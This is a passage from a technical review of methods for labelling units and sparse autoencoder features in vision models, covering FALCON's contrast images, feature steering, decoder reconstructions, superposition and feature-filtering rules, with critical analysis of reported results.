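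The komondor unit comes from a SimCLR model with a smaller network, a ResNet-18. Of its six best words, "white" and "dog" also describe the contrast images, on which the unit activates only weakly. Neither property is enough to activate it, so FALCON removes those two words and keeps "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". Another unit in this model responds to ambulances. Its contrast images show vans and similar vehicles, and the remaining words include "ambulance" and "side", which suggests that the unit responds to emergency vehicles seen from the side.

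### Losing a correct word

Kalibhat and colleagues acknowledge that a discarded word can be relevant to the strongly activating images, as "dog" is to images of komondors, but they want words that distinguish those images from similar ones. The remaining words are therefore not a complete description, and someone who reads only "shaggy, coat, corded" might expect the unit to respond to a rug.

The step can cause larger errors when a unit responds only to two properties together. If the ambulance unit's contrast images had included ambulances seen from the front and ordinary vans seen from the side, FALCON would have discarded both "ambulance" and "side", because each word fits images that activate the unit only weakly. The two words together describe the unit well, but the method has no way to keep the combination.

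Such losses are more likely when there are few contrast images. If FALCON's cut-off of 0.08 for words also applies to contrast images, a single caption with a similarity of 0.35 is enough to discard a word when there are four or fewer contrast images. One komondor photograph that happens to activate the unit only weakly could then remove "komondor". This could easily happen if several units respond to komondors, because the other units would still make the photograph's representation similar to μ.

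### Too many contrast images, or none

The limit of 0.7 is stricter for some models than for others. The dot product of two random images' representations is, on average, the squared length of the mean representation, which is at least 2,048 times the square of the average activation. For the DINO ResNet-50, whose average activation is about 0.021, this minimum is roughly 0.9, so most photographs probably pass the similarity condition whether or not they resemble the strongly activating ones. Words from such a mixed set would rarely reach the cut-off, so FALCON would discard very little. For SimCLR the minimum is only about 0.1, so the limit could exclude unrelated images.

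Even so, Kalibhat and colleagues report that one pair of DINO units had no contrast images at all. This may be because the probe dataset contains no near misses, such as grey lighthouses, or because the strongly activating images have too little in common. Averaging dissimilar vectors gives a short μ, and since no representation is longer than 1, its dot product with μ can't exceed the length of μ. If eleven strongly activating images in SimCLR have shortened representations whose average dot product with one another is 0.4, the length of μ is at most 0.67, and no photograph in any dataset could have a dot product with μ as high as 0.7.

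When FALCON has no contrast images for a feature, it keeps all the words except the general ones that it always removes. The resulting label hasn't been tested against contrast images, so the lack of them isn't evidence that the label is specific. Kalibhat and colleagues don't compare labels made with and without contrast images, so their paper doesn't show how much using them helps.

### Steering a feature in a blank image

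Contrast images have to exist before anyone can find them. Ferrando and colleagues avoid this problem by activating the feature themselves. They give the image encoder of a multimodal model a plain white image and, at one layer, add the feature's direction w to the vector at every position p:

h′(p) = h(p) + s·w

The strength s is a constant chosen using 500 features. The rest of the model then runs as usual. The prompt is a statement that the image highlights some visual or semantic element, followed by a request for a one-sentence description. Black images and random noise worked about as well as white images.

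The white image contains no scenery that the model could mistake for the feature. The usual method labelled the branch feature as a perched bird, whereas steering produced "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries". Steering also needs only one image per feature, while the usual method must first run the whole probe dataset through the encoder.

Ferrando and colleagues also combined the two methods by adding the feature's direction while the model processed the five top images. The table compares the labels on the generated-image test described earlier. The SAEs come from a middle layer of each encoder, and the top images have heatmaps.

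| Source of the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 67.5% | 65.5% |
| Top five images | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Top five images with steering | 83.8% | 83.3% |

Steering alone did worst in both models, but its labels depend on the feature. In a control experiment on 1,000 Gemma 3 features, labels from adding random directions of the same length scored 44%, compared with 69% for the real directions.

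This test can't detect the error that steering is meant to prevent. An image generated from "bird perched on a branch" contains a branch, so it activates a branch feature even though the label names the wrong thing. The overlap test is stricter, because a segmentation model would outline the bird while the feature is active on the branch. On that test, labels from steering scored 0.211 for Gemma 3 and 0.220 for InternVL3, slightly better than labels from top images with heatmaps (0.198 and 0.201). Labels from top images with the inactive patches blacked out did as well as steering or slightly better.

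The combined method had the best scores on the first test but kept most of the bias towards animals. Adding steering to heatmaps reduced the number of InternVL3's background features with animal labels only from 125 to 117, and adding it to blacked-out patches reduced the number from 19 to 13. Hiding the surroundings therefore prevented far more of these labels than steering did.

Steering may be most useful for checking labels derived from top images. Ferrando and colleagues found that these labels scored better when they were similar in meaning to the steering labels. This makes sense because the two methods are prone to different mistakes.

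One mistake specific to steering is that the language model may describe something that comes from neither the image nor the feature. Labels improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. But when Ferrando and colleagues gave all three models the white image without steering, the two smaller models described a blank white space, while the largest described a stylised bird in flight. The prompt may encourage this, because it states that there is something to describe. A label that mentions a bird is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless the researchers also check what the model writes without steering.

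### Editing a feature and decoding the result

Ferrando and colleagues' method also requires an encoder that is connected to a language model, which a self-supervised model such as DINOv3 normally isn't. RecSAEI, the method of Gu and colleagues, instead turns the changed representation back into a picture. At each patch where the feature is active, it replaces the patch vector h(p) with

h′(p) = h(p) + (m − 1)·z(p)·w

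where z(p) is the feature's activation at that patch, w is its direction and m is a multiplier. With m = 1 nothing changes, m = 0 removes the feature, and m = 2 doubles it. If h(p) is (2.6, 1.7), the activation is 3 and the direction is (0.8, 0.6), removing the feature gives (0.2, −0.1) and doubling it gives (5.0, 3.5).

The formula changes only the component of the original vector that belongs to the feature. If the SAE instead rebuilt the whole vector from a code with the activation changed, the picture would also show the SAE's errors, because an SAE never rebuilds a vector perfectly. Gu and colleagues apply the formula only to the most active patches, choosing the smallest set that holds at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. Because the formula multiplies the existing activation, it can strengthen or weaken a feature but can't introduce it where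 it is absent.

The changed vectors pass through the last layer of the encoder and then into a decoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct photographs from patch vectors. Researchers compare the pictures it produces when they weaken a feature and when they strengthen it. The top images for one bird feature suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fitted the tail's pose, its prominence, or the bird being in flight. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the feature, the tail became whiter, which favours colour over the other explanations.

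The class token needs a different procedure, because the decoder accepts only patch vectors. Gu and colleagues trained a second SAE on the class token and looked for the patch features that contribute to each of its features. They score a patch feature by

Σ |z(p)·q(p)|

where the sum runs over the most influential patches, and q(p) measures how strongly the class-token feature would react if the vector at patch p moved slightly in the patch feature's direction. A patch feature therefore scores highly only if it is both active and influential. They then move the patch vectors along a mixture of the highest-scoring directions and decode the result.

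### Photographs compared with reconstructions

Gu and colleagues measured what each kind of evidence adds. For each of four image collections they took 1,000 features, after a preselection that removed dead and dense ones among others, and chose five pairs of new photographs per feature. The two photographs in a pair had to be more similar overall than 99% of random pairs, while the feature's activation in one had to be less than 15% of its activation in the other. GPT-5.6-Terra, a multimodal model, saw the evidence and chose the photograph with the higher activation. Guessing would give 50%. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs. The results for DINOv3 were:

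| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Low-activation photographs helped most. On NABirds, adding them to the top images raised accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for reconstructions. Gu and colleagues selected them only for low activation, whereas FALCON also requires contrast images to resemble the top images. Photographs in a collection of birds or cars are all fairly similar, so almost any low-activation image there works as a contrast image. In ImageNet, a low-activation image may show something entirely unrelated, and the gain was only 2.2 points.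 These results are good evidence for the idea behind FALCON's contrast images, and they suggest that the similarity requirement matters most in a varied collection.

Reconstructions seem to contain information that the photographs lack. Adding them raised accuracy on the bird and car collections by 1.0 to 1.9 points, whether or not GPT-5.6-Terra had already seen low-activation images. Adding them last raised accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, including all four for SigLIP 2, with gains of 0.4 to 1.6 points. If reconstructions made no difference and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, seven or more increases would occur about 4% of the time.

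The exception is DINOv3 on ImageNet, where reconstructions lowered accuracy at the last step from 76.9% to 76.2%. This drop could be chance, since each percentage is based on 5,000 pairs and has a standard error of about 0.6 points. But without low-activation images, reconstructions lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%, which is hard to attribute to chance. The prompt told GPT-5.6-Terra to look for a property that matched both the highlighted region and the change in the reconstructions, so misleading reconstructions may have led it away from a correct interpretation of the photographs.

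In a smaller experiment with 200 NABirds features, GPT-5.6-Terra wrote a one-sentence description from each set of images and then made its predictions from the description alone. The benefit of reconstructions mostly disappeared in this setup.

| Evidence | Predicting from the images | Predicting from a description of them |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 65.4% | 64.7% |
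| Top and low-activation images | 69.4% | 67.3% |
| All three kinds of image | 72.9% | 67.1% |

When low-activation photographs were already available, adding reconstructions improved predictions from images by 3.5 points but did not improve predictions from descriptions. On this evidence, researchers who only need a written label would gain little from a decoder. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to how little information fits in a concise sentence.

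### What a decoder may add

A decoder has to produce a complete photograph from patch vectors that don't contain all of its details. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) developed the family of decoders that Gu and colleagues use, and measured how much detail the vectors preserve. The earlier design, which uses only the encoder's last layer, reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 18.93 decibels, equivalent to a typical error per pixel of 11% of the brightness range. Adding up the outputs of 23 layers of DINOv3 raised the ratio to 27.03 decibels, an error of about 4%. Gu and colleagues used decoders whose names mark them as last-layer versions, so much of what their pictures show must come from the decoder.

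The decoder's training rewards filling these gaps convincingly. *RAE-AR* (2026), which uses decoders of this kind to generate images, describes a loss with three parts. The first two penalise differences between pixels and differences that matter to perception. The third is adversarial, meaning a second network tries to tell reconstructions from real photographs and the decoder is penalised whenever that network succeeds. A decoder trained this way does better by inventing realistic feathers than by leaving a blur.

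Detail that the decoder invents could bring back the problem that the intervention was supposed to solve. If a feature responds to webbed feet, and nearly all the webbed feet in the decoder's training photographs are near water, strengthening the feature might make the decoder draw water as well as feet. An observer who saw the two change together could conclude that the feature responds to water. Comparing a changed reconstruction with an unchanged one, as Gu and colleagues do, removes the errors that both pictures share, but not the detail that the decoder adds in response to the change.

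Gu and colleagues ran a partial check by feeding the decoded pictures back into the encoder. The activation moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases for features of the patch SAE, where chance would give about 50%, and in 87.0% for class-token features. In the failed cases, the picture isn't a reliable illustration of the feature, even if the visible change is clear.

A change that greatly raises a feature inside the model can lower it in the decoded picture. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues moved the patch vectors straight along the gradient, the direction that raises a class-token feature fastest. The feature rose by 342.5 inside the model, but after decoding and re-encoding it was 18.5 lower than for the unchanged reconstruction. A change of the same overall size, made from a mixture of 256 patch-feature directions, raised the feature by 99.8 inside the model, and 33.9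 of that increase remained after decoding and re-encoding. Researchers could use the same re-encoding check to discard misleading pictures before showing them to anyone. The check would not detect the invented water, because a picture with both webbed feet and water would activate the feature as intended.

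## Features that make sense only in groups or along learned directions

DINO's unit 763 responds strongly to both fly agarics and corals, so a check of individual units will reject it as uninterpretable. The unit can still help represent something recognisable, because a model can encode a property in a combination of units, none of which tracks the property alone.

### Three properties in two units

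Suppose DINO's units 763 and 1927 have the following values on three kinds of photograph. The values are made up, but their pattern follows the images Kalibhat and colleagues describe for these units. DINO's activation threshold is 0.14.

| Photograph | Unit 763 | Unit 1927 | 0.71 × each, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Rocket | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Morel | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

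Unit 763 exceeds the threshold on corals and morels, and unit 1927 on rockets and morels, so both look polysemantic. Researchers could treat the units as a group and pick out the morels by requiring both to exceed 0.14. They could also use the direction (0.71, 0.71), multiplying each unit's value by 0.71 and requiring the sum to exceed 0.20.

This is superposition, because the model represents three properties with only two units. If a photograph shows both a coral and a rocket, and their contributions add up, both units have the value 0.22 and either rule would misclassify the photograph as a morel. Superposition therefore works only if few of the properties occur together. Rotating the axes can't solve the problem. A rotation could give each of two properties at right angles its own axis, but a plane has no third direction at right angles to both.

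A representation with 2,048 units has far more room. Two random directions in it typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero (1/√2048), so a model can use many more than 2,048 directions with little overlap between any two. Chiaburu and colleagues spell out the assumption behind SAEs, known as the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a representation h of p numbers is approximately a weighted sum of m directions,

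h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where each direction has length 1 and m is much larger than p. The overlap |d_k · d_l| between any two directions is at most a small number δ, and only a few of the m strengths z differ from zero. The hypothesis also holds that people can understand each direction, which doesn't follow from the numerical conditions. Chiaburu and colleagues also cite work suggesting that some properties occupy several dimensions, in which case a single direction would capture only part of them.

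### FALCON's search for groups

Kalibhat and colleagues search for groups of units rather than directions. For each probe image, they list the units that exceed α, the single threshold for the whole model, and then collect the images with identical lists. A group of units counts as interpretable if more than 10 images share its list and the average CLIP similarity of those images is above the cut-off γ.

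An image on which only units 763 and 1927 exceed α belongs to a different group from one on which unit 1007 does so too. Every image therefore belongs to exactly one group. (Images on which no unit exceeds α share an empty list, but their similarity should be too low to pass.)

The published examples are pairs of DINO units. Unit 763 has no clear meaning alone, but its meaning becomes clear when it is paired with another unit. Images that strongly activate both 763 and 1927 show only the texture of morels, without the fly agarics, corals or rockets that appear when the units are viewed individually. Images that strongly activate both 763 and 1007 show the patterns of coral reefs.

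To label a group, FALCON crops each image to the area where the heatmaps of all the group's units overlap. It also requires contrast images to have low values for every unit in the group, which excludes the most informative near misses, images that strongly activate only some of the units. For example, a rocket activates unit 1927 strongly, so it can't serve as a contrast image for the pair 763 and 1927, although it would help to show that the pair's concept depends on both units.

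### What the group counts mean

The table lists, for each of six ResNet-50 models, the number of interpretable groups and the number of units that pass the minimum count individually. The last column is a lower bound on the number of groups with more than one unit, assuming α is the same for groups and single units.

| Model | Interpretable groups | Different words in their labels | Units that pass individually | Groups that must combine units |
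|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 293 | 676 | 449 | 0 |
| BYOL | 281 | 477 | 525 | 0 |
| MoCo | 271 | 559 | 362 | 0 |
| SimSiam | 249 | 578 | 164 | 85 |
| SwAV | 182 | 417 | 123 | 59 |
| Trained on labels | 91 | 183 | 14 | 77 |

The last column is needed because a "group" can be a single unit. Kalibhat and colleagues report that a large percentage of groups have only one or two units, although some have up to nine. A single-unit group needs more than 10 images, so its unit must have passed the minimum count. In principle, all 293 of SimCLR's groups could be single units. SimSiam has only 164 passing units, so at least 85 of its 249 groups must contain more than one unit.

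Every unit in a group exceeds α on all of that group's images, so each unit must also have met the minimum image count on its own. At the same α, searching for groups therefore helps only with units that met the minimum but respond to unrelated things, by separating their images. In the model trained on labels, all 91 groups would have to be combinations of the same 14 units.

Kalibhat and colleagues conclude that groups explain much more of the representation than individual units do, and they suggest that researchers could use a lower α for groups. If the published counts are based on a lower α, they aren't comparable with the shares of single units that pass. If they are based on the same α, the groups contain only units that had already passed.

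The number of groups isn't a share of the representation, because one unit can belong to many groups, so SimCLR's 293 groups are not 14% of its 2,048 units. The counts do imply a minimum share of the images, because each group contains at least 11 images and no image belongs to two groups. SimCLR's groups cover at least 3,223 of the 50,000 images (6.4%), and those of the model trained on labels cover at least 1,001 (2%). Kalibhat and colleagues don't report the share of units that belong to at least one interpretable group, which is the figure that could be compared with the share of single units that pass.

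The labels are also less specific than the morel example suggests. "White" and "head" are among the five most frequent words for all six models, and both would fit thousands of photographs.

### Would any second condition narrow the images?

Requiring a second unit to be active always reduces the number of images, and a smaller set might look more coherent just because it is smaller. Kalibhat and colleagues report no control for this, but we can work out part of what such a control would show.

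Suppose half of a unit's several hundred strongly activating images show corals and half show morels. Eleven images drawn at random from this set have the same average similarity as the full set, apart from the small advantage that FALCON's formula gives to small groups. The chance that all eleven show the same thing is only about 1 in 1,000. A smaller set is therefore not usually more coherent. But DINO has about 341 passing units, which form 57,970 pairs. If every pair shared eleven images and the overlap were random, more than 50 pairs would look perfectly coherent by chance. So a few well-chosen pairs are weak evidence, and a fair test would compare all the pairs with random subsets of the same sizes.

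Random subsets would still be too easy a comparison for larger groups. The final values of a ResNet can't be negative, so if k units exceed α on two images, the dot product of their representations is at least kα². In SimCLR this minimum is 0.23 for two units and 0.92 for eight. Since the dot product can't exceed 1, all the images in an eight-unit group must have almost the same representation. They will probably look alike because the model gives similar representations to similar images, whatever the eight units mean individually.

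A stricter control would take one image from each group and find its nearest neighbours in the whole representation. If these neighbours were as similar to one another as the group's images, the list of units would add nothing to the explanation. The DINO pairs are less open to this objection, because sharing two units above 0.14 guarantees a dot product of only 0.04. A better control for these pairs would match unit 763 with other units that share about as many images with it as unit 1927 does.

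### One unit in one model, several in another

Kalibhat and colleagues also ran an experiment that supports the idea of combined units without using joint thresholds. They took two ResNet-18 models, one trained with SimCLR and one with MoCo, and learned a matrix Z that predicts SimCLR's representations from MoCo's by minimising

‖Zᵀ H_MoCo − H_SimCLR‖²

where each H contains the representations of the same images. For a SimCLR unit with a known label, they looked up the MoCo units with unusually large weights in Z, more than four standard deviations above the mean weight. They then checked whether the images that most strongly activated those MoCo units fitted the label.

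| SimCLR unit and part of its label | Matching MoCo units |
|---|---|
| 10: komondor, shaggy | 139, 417 |
| 499: pineapple, fruit | 139, 246 |
| 8: red curtain, theatre | 56, 165 |
| 108: glass, bottle cap | 405, 493 |
| 56: car wheel, tire | 418, 511 |
| 116: wild dog, spotted | 68, 412, 435 |
| 280: staircase, stair railing | 24 |

Of the seven SimCLR units that Kalibhat and colleagues present as examples, six each correspond to a combination of MoCo units. MoCo's unit 139 helps represent both komondors and pineapples, combined with a different unit for each. On its own, unit 139 might seem uninterpretable, but SimCLR has a separate unit for each concept. Kalibhat and colleagues give no success rate, so their examples don't show how often a property spread over several units in one model has its own unit in another.

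### From groups to learned directions

This method requires a second model that already has labelled units, but researchers can also look for directions within a single representation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions at right angles, starting with the one along which the representations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. Non-negative matrix factorisation rebuilds each representation by adding parts, without subtracting any.

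PCA can't find more directions than the representation has units, so unlike an SAE it can't separate three properties represented in two dimensions. Chiaburu and colleagues trace the idea behind SAEs to work from the 1990s that rebuilt natural images from a few elements of a large learned set. They also cite a study of language models in which SAE features were less polysemantic than directions from PCA or ICA, particularly in early layers.

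### Rating every layer of a vision transformer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a large human comparison of SAE features and ordinary units. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the layers of DINOv2, CLIP and a vision transformer trained on labels, and accepted only SAEs that left less than 15% of the variation unexplained. For each layer, they drew 640 displays at random from both SAE features and ordinary units. Raters saw the strongly activating images without knowing whether they came from a feature or a unit. They rated whether each display was interpretable as "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0), and added a brief explanation.

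The researchers and 16 recruits from outside the field rated the displays. Both groups rated SAE features higher than units in every layer. This is fairly strong evidence that people find SAE features easier to recognise, since the raters were blind to the comparison and the non-experts agreed with the experts. But the results are average ratings, not shares of interpretable features. An average of 0.7 could mean that raters said "yes" to 70% of the displays, or "yes" to 40% and "maybe" to the rest. Raters also did not have to predict how a feature would respond to a new image.

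Ratings were lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Some middle-layer features took raters considerable effort to recognise, such as those that responded to vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects. Some features were also hard to describe concisely even when their images and patches showed a clear pattern.

They then annotated 200 features in each layer of the three models, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them into categories. Features in early layers mostly respond to colours, lines and other simple patterns, and those in later layers to parts of objects and whole objects. The table gives examples from the transformer trained on labels, whose layers are numbered from 0.

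| Layer | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| 0 | L-shaped corners |
| 3 | The upper half of a curve |
| 3 | The left side of an object |
| 5 | The foreheads of various animals |
| 9 | Graffiti |
| 10 | Freight cars |

The corner feature responds only when the corner fits within a single patch, not when it is split across several. A viewer could easily miss this when looking at whole images, since two photographs with equally visible corners can give opposite results. Showing the most active patch alongside the image made features much easier to interpret.

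Some SAE features also make more sense as a group. Each curve feature in an early layer responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. Position features each respond to certain rows, columns or patches, and together they cover the whole image. Someone could label each feature individually, but would have to compare them to see that the model represents orientation and position systematically.

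### Do the features matter to the model?

A direction might look meaningful to people but have no effect on what the model does. The same researchers therefore compared how well small sets of units and small sets of SAE features account for a classification. They chose the k most influential units or features in each layer and measured

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the score of the target class relative to the average class, C is the chosen set, G is the full set and ∅ is the empty one. A value of 1 means that the chosen set produces the same class score as the full set. They averaged the result over different values of k for 1,500 ImageNet images.

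| Model | Ordinary units | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on labels | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

SAE features did much better for all three models, though the comparison is not quite even. The full set for SAEs also includes an error term for each layer, which contains everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The method can choose this term like any other feature, and one published example includes one. Choosing a single error term could restore a lot of information that no interpretable feature contains.

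The graffiti feature provides a more direct test. Freight cars in ImageNet photographs often have graffiti on them, and the transformer uses graffiti as evidence for a freight car. Removing this feature, and a misleading feature in each of six other classes, made the model better at distinguishing photographs of the real class from photographs that showed only the misleading property. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. These features therefore affected the model's decisions in the way their labels suggested.

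### What 74% and 28% count in DINOv3

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 SAE features with 100 units in a convolutional version of DINOv3 and reported "success rates" of 74% for the SAE features and 28% for the units. These rates do not measure the share of features that people can understand.

The comparison used generated images instead of photographs. Zhou, Luo and colleagues start from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic image in many small steps, and push each step towards higher activation. The aim is to draw images x from the distribution

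q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of the image under the diffusion model, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how strongly activation counts. With β = 0 the images are ordinary samples from the diffusion model, and a larger β favours images with higher activations.

GPT-5.4 saw four such images for each unit or feature and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly they shared a concept. A rating of 3 ("reasonably visible") or 4 ("very clear") counted as a success. SAE features averaged 2.90 and units averaged 2.24.

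The difference of 46 percentage points is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may partly reflect how the features were selected. GPT-5.4's average of 2.90 is the same as its average in the paper's main rating study, which used 100 SAE features that Zhou, Luo and colleagues describe as having high activations. If the comparison reused those features, it was between SAE features with strong responses and units drawn at random.

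No humans rated the units. In the main study, four people rated the generated images for the SAE features, and their average ratings ranged from 2.31 to 3.57. This range is wider than the 0.66 gap between units and SAE features, so the success rate at a cut-off of 2.5 would probably depend heavily on the rater. When Zhou, Luo and colleagues replaced the image generator with one trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

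An SAE feature can also combine several things. In one example, images with moderate activation mostly showed the green surface and lines of a tennis court, and images with high activation showed a tennis ball. Someone who saw only the high-activation images would label the feature "tennis ball" and miss the court.

### When two measures disagree

On photographs of birds, DINOv2's units had higher Monosemanticity Scores than SAE features in all four layers that Chiaburu and colleagues examined, but the SAE features had higher Autointerpretability Scores.

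| Layer | Monosemanticity: units | Monosemanticity: SAE | Autointerpretability: units | Autointerpretability: SAE | Units left out of the second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 0.0602 | 0.0500 | 0.276 | 0.349 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0612 | 0.0447 | 0.238 | 0.297 | 127 |
| 5 | 0.0609 | 0.0552 | 0.277 | 0.397 | 167 |
| 2 | 0.0610 | 0.0605 | 0.297 | 0.299 | 181 |

The Monosemanticity Scores are weak evidence of which is easier to understand, because the study's formula penalises features that are active on few images. The units' scores also barely change between layers, although the early and final layers of a vision transformer respond to very different things.

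The Autointerpretability Score, which correlates predicted with actual activations, has a different problem. A correlation is undefined if all the values are zero, and Chiaburu and colleagues left out every unit whose predicted and actual activations were all zero. They selected 200 units per layer, but the average for layer 2 is based on only 19. This is probably because activations are rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with the unit's maximum at 10. If one patch has an extreme value, all ordinary responses round to 0.

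It isn't obvious how to count these units. The language model predicted them exactly, but only because there was nothing to predict. Counting them as failures would lower the units' average in layer 2 from 0.297 to 0.03, and counting them as perfect predictions would raise it to 0.93. We therefore can't tell from the early layers whether units or SAE features are easier to predict. The final layer provides better evidence because only two units are missing there, and SAE features still score higher.

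Even that result depends on which features were counted. Chiaburu and colleagues kept the 200 units and the 200 SAE features with the highest average activation among those that were active often enough. The patch vectors in this version of DINOv2 have 384 units, while the SAE has 12,288 features, so they kept 52% of the units but only 1.6% of the SAE features.

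## Filtering sparse autoencoder features before explanation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a vision model usually has thousands of features. Explaining each one takes example images, calls to a language model and sometimes volunteers' time, so researchers explain only some of them. They discard features that seem unsuitable, often rank the rest, and test a few hundred or a thousand.

### Dead and rare features

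A dead feature has no strongly activating images, so it can't be explained. In a TopK SAE, training adjusts only the K features with the largest activations for each patch, so a feature that is never among them stops learning. Chiaburu and colleagues try to revive dead features by adding a loss term that trains up to 512 of them to reconstruct what the active features missed. Recent vision SAEs have few dead features. Colin and colleagues report 2.5% for CLIP, 1.0% for the smaller model trained on labels and 0.0% for the other four models. Gu and colleagues count between 0 and 231 dead features among 16,384.

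A feature can also appear dead because the probe data lack the inputs that activate it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) shows this for an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B. On 10 million tokens (words or parts of words), 15% of the features never fired when the text came in passages of 256 tokens. This fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and to 1% with short passages from a collection closer to the training data.

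Researchers remove rare features for the same reason they set a minimum count for units. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) required each feature of a CLIP SAE to have at least 20 activations, which removed 42% of the 30,000 features and left 17,455. Chiaburu and colleagues first average each feature's patch values into a 4-by-4 grid per image. They then keep a feature only if it is above zero in more than 320 grid cells, the total number of cells in 20 images. That threshold is 0.35% of the cells in CUB's 5,794 images but 0.44% of those in Caltech 101's 4,572 images, so the rule is stricter for the smaller collection.

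### Dense features

A practical reason to exclude dense features is that a label that fits most images gives little information about any one of them. Colin and colleagues exclude features active on more than 10% of patches, which removes about 7 to 90 candidates per model.

They cite *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) for this rule, although that paper argues against dismissing dense features as training noise. Sun and colleagues studied language models and found that dense features tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. When they removed the part of the representation that these features describe and retrained the SAE, fewer dense features appeared, which suggests that the density comes from the representation and not from a fault in training. Some of the features track a word's position or part of speech. Vision models have comparable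 features, such as features for rows and columns of patches. Excluding them makes sense in a study of object properties, but they are still part of what the SAE has learned.

Gu and colleagues give two different limits for excluding features that are active too often, and the one they used was probably 1% of patches. In the main text, they exclude features active on more than 0.1% of images. In the appendix, they define dense features as those with a frequency above 10⁻², or 1%, without specifying whether they mean images or patches. But they also call a feature "almost dead" below 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, which makes sense only for patches, because the 50,000 ImageNet validation images contain 12.8 million patches of the size used. A limit of 0.1% of images would also be hard to reconcile with the experiment, because each feature needs five test pairs and the limit would leave only features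 active on five or fewer of CUB's 5,794 images.

By the appendix's definition, 363 to 544 of the SAE's 16,384 features are dense, depending on the encoder and image collection. These are only 2% to 3% of the features, but they account for a much larger share of activations. About 32 features are active on each patch. If 363 features each fire on more than 1% of patches, they make up at least 3.6 of those 32 on average, or 11%. For 544 features, the minimum is 17%.

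### Features active on backgrounds

Gu and colleagues also remove features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. NABirds, CUB and Cars come with boxes around the bird or car, and for ImageNet an object detector uses the category name to draw them. The filter suits a study of fine distinctions between birds or cars, but it also removes features that are easy to name. Chiaburu and colleagues' user study included two features from CUB photographs, one for branches and one for water. Most participants recognised both, but a background filter would probably have removed them.

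Background features can also reveal mistakes in a classifier. Dreyer and colleagues trained one to separate melanomas from other skin lesions, using representations from a medical version of CLIP. Two of the most influential SAE features responded to red or pink hues in the background. When the researchers made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell by about 21 percentage points. Filtering out background features might have hidden this problem.

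### Ranking by activation or class labels

Chiaburu and colleagues select their 200 features by average activation over all images. A strong response gives a language model more evidence for an explanation than a weak one, and strongly activating features may also be more coherent. Across the 17,455 CLIP features, Dreyer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between a feature's average activation on its 20 top images and how similar those images looked. Most features had both weak activations and dissimilar images.

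Choosing strongly active features from that SAE would therefore produce a more coherent set than choosing at random. This result doesn't transfer directly to the ranking used by Chiaburu and colleagues, because an average over all images also depends on how often a feature fires, and firing frequency was less closely related to similarity.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) describes features by frequency and average activation, and adds a measure based on class labels. For each class c, it adds up the feature's activations on images of that class and divides by the total to get a share p(c). The label entropy is

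entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Label entropy is zero if every image used to describe the feature has the same label, and it rises as the activation spreads over more classes. The study uses such statistics to explore features, but keeping only features with low entropy would favor some polysemantic features over ones with simple names. With logarithms to base 2, a feature split evenly between mushrooms and water towers has an entropy of 1, while a feature for stripes, spread evenly over 16 classes of animals and objects, has an entropy of 4.

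### Ranking by importance for a prediction

Colin and colleagues select features that contribute to a classification. They train a linear classifier on each model's representations, using ImageNet labels, and measure a feature's importance on an image as

importance = activation × gradient

The gradient is how fast the class score rises as the activation increases. A feature with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 has an importance of 1, while one with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 has an importance of 0.1.

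Dreyer and colleagues tested a similar measure, activation times gradient, by deleting CLIP's SAE features one after another. The score for the correct class fell faster when they deleted features in order of this measure than in order of activation alone, so a strongly active feature can evidently matter little to the result.

Colin and colleagues grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 559 broader ones, drew one image from each, and took the three most important features per image. They used the same images for every model, so the selected features play comparable roles in each. The selection depends on ImageNet labels, even for the self-supervised DINOv2 and DINOv3, so it would rarely include a feature that helps separate foreground from background but doesn't help distinguish between classes.

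The same feature can also be among the top three for several images. In the larger model trained on labels, 1,305 different features filled the 1,677 top-three places, but in CLIP only 545 did. If every place counts equally, each of those CLIP features is counted about three times on average.

### Three pipelines compared

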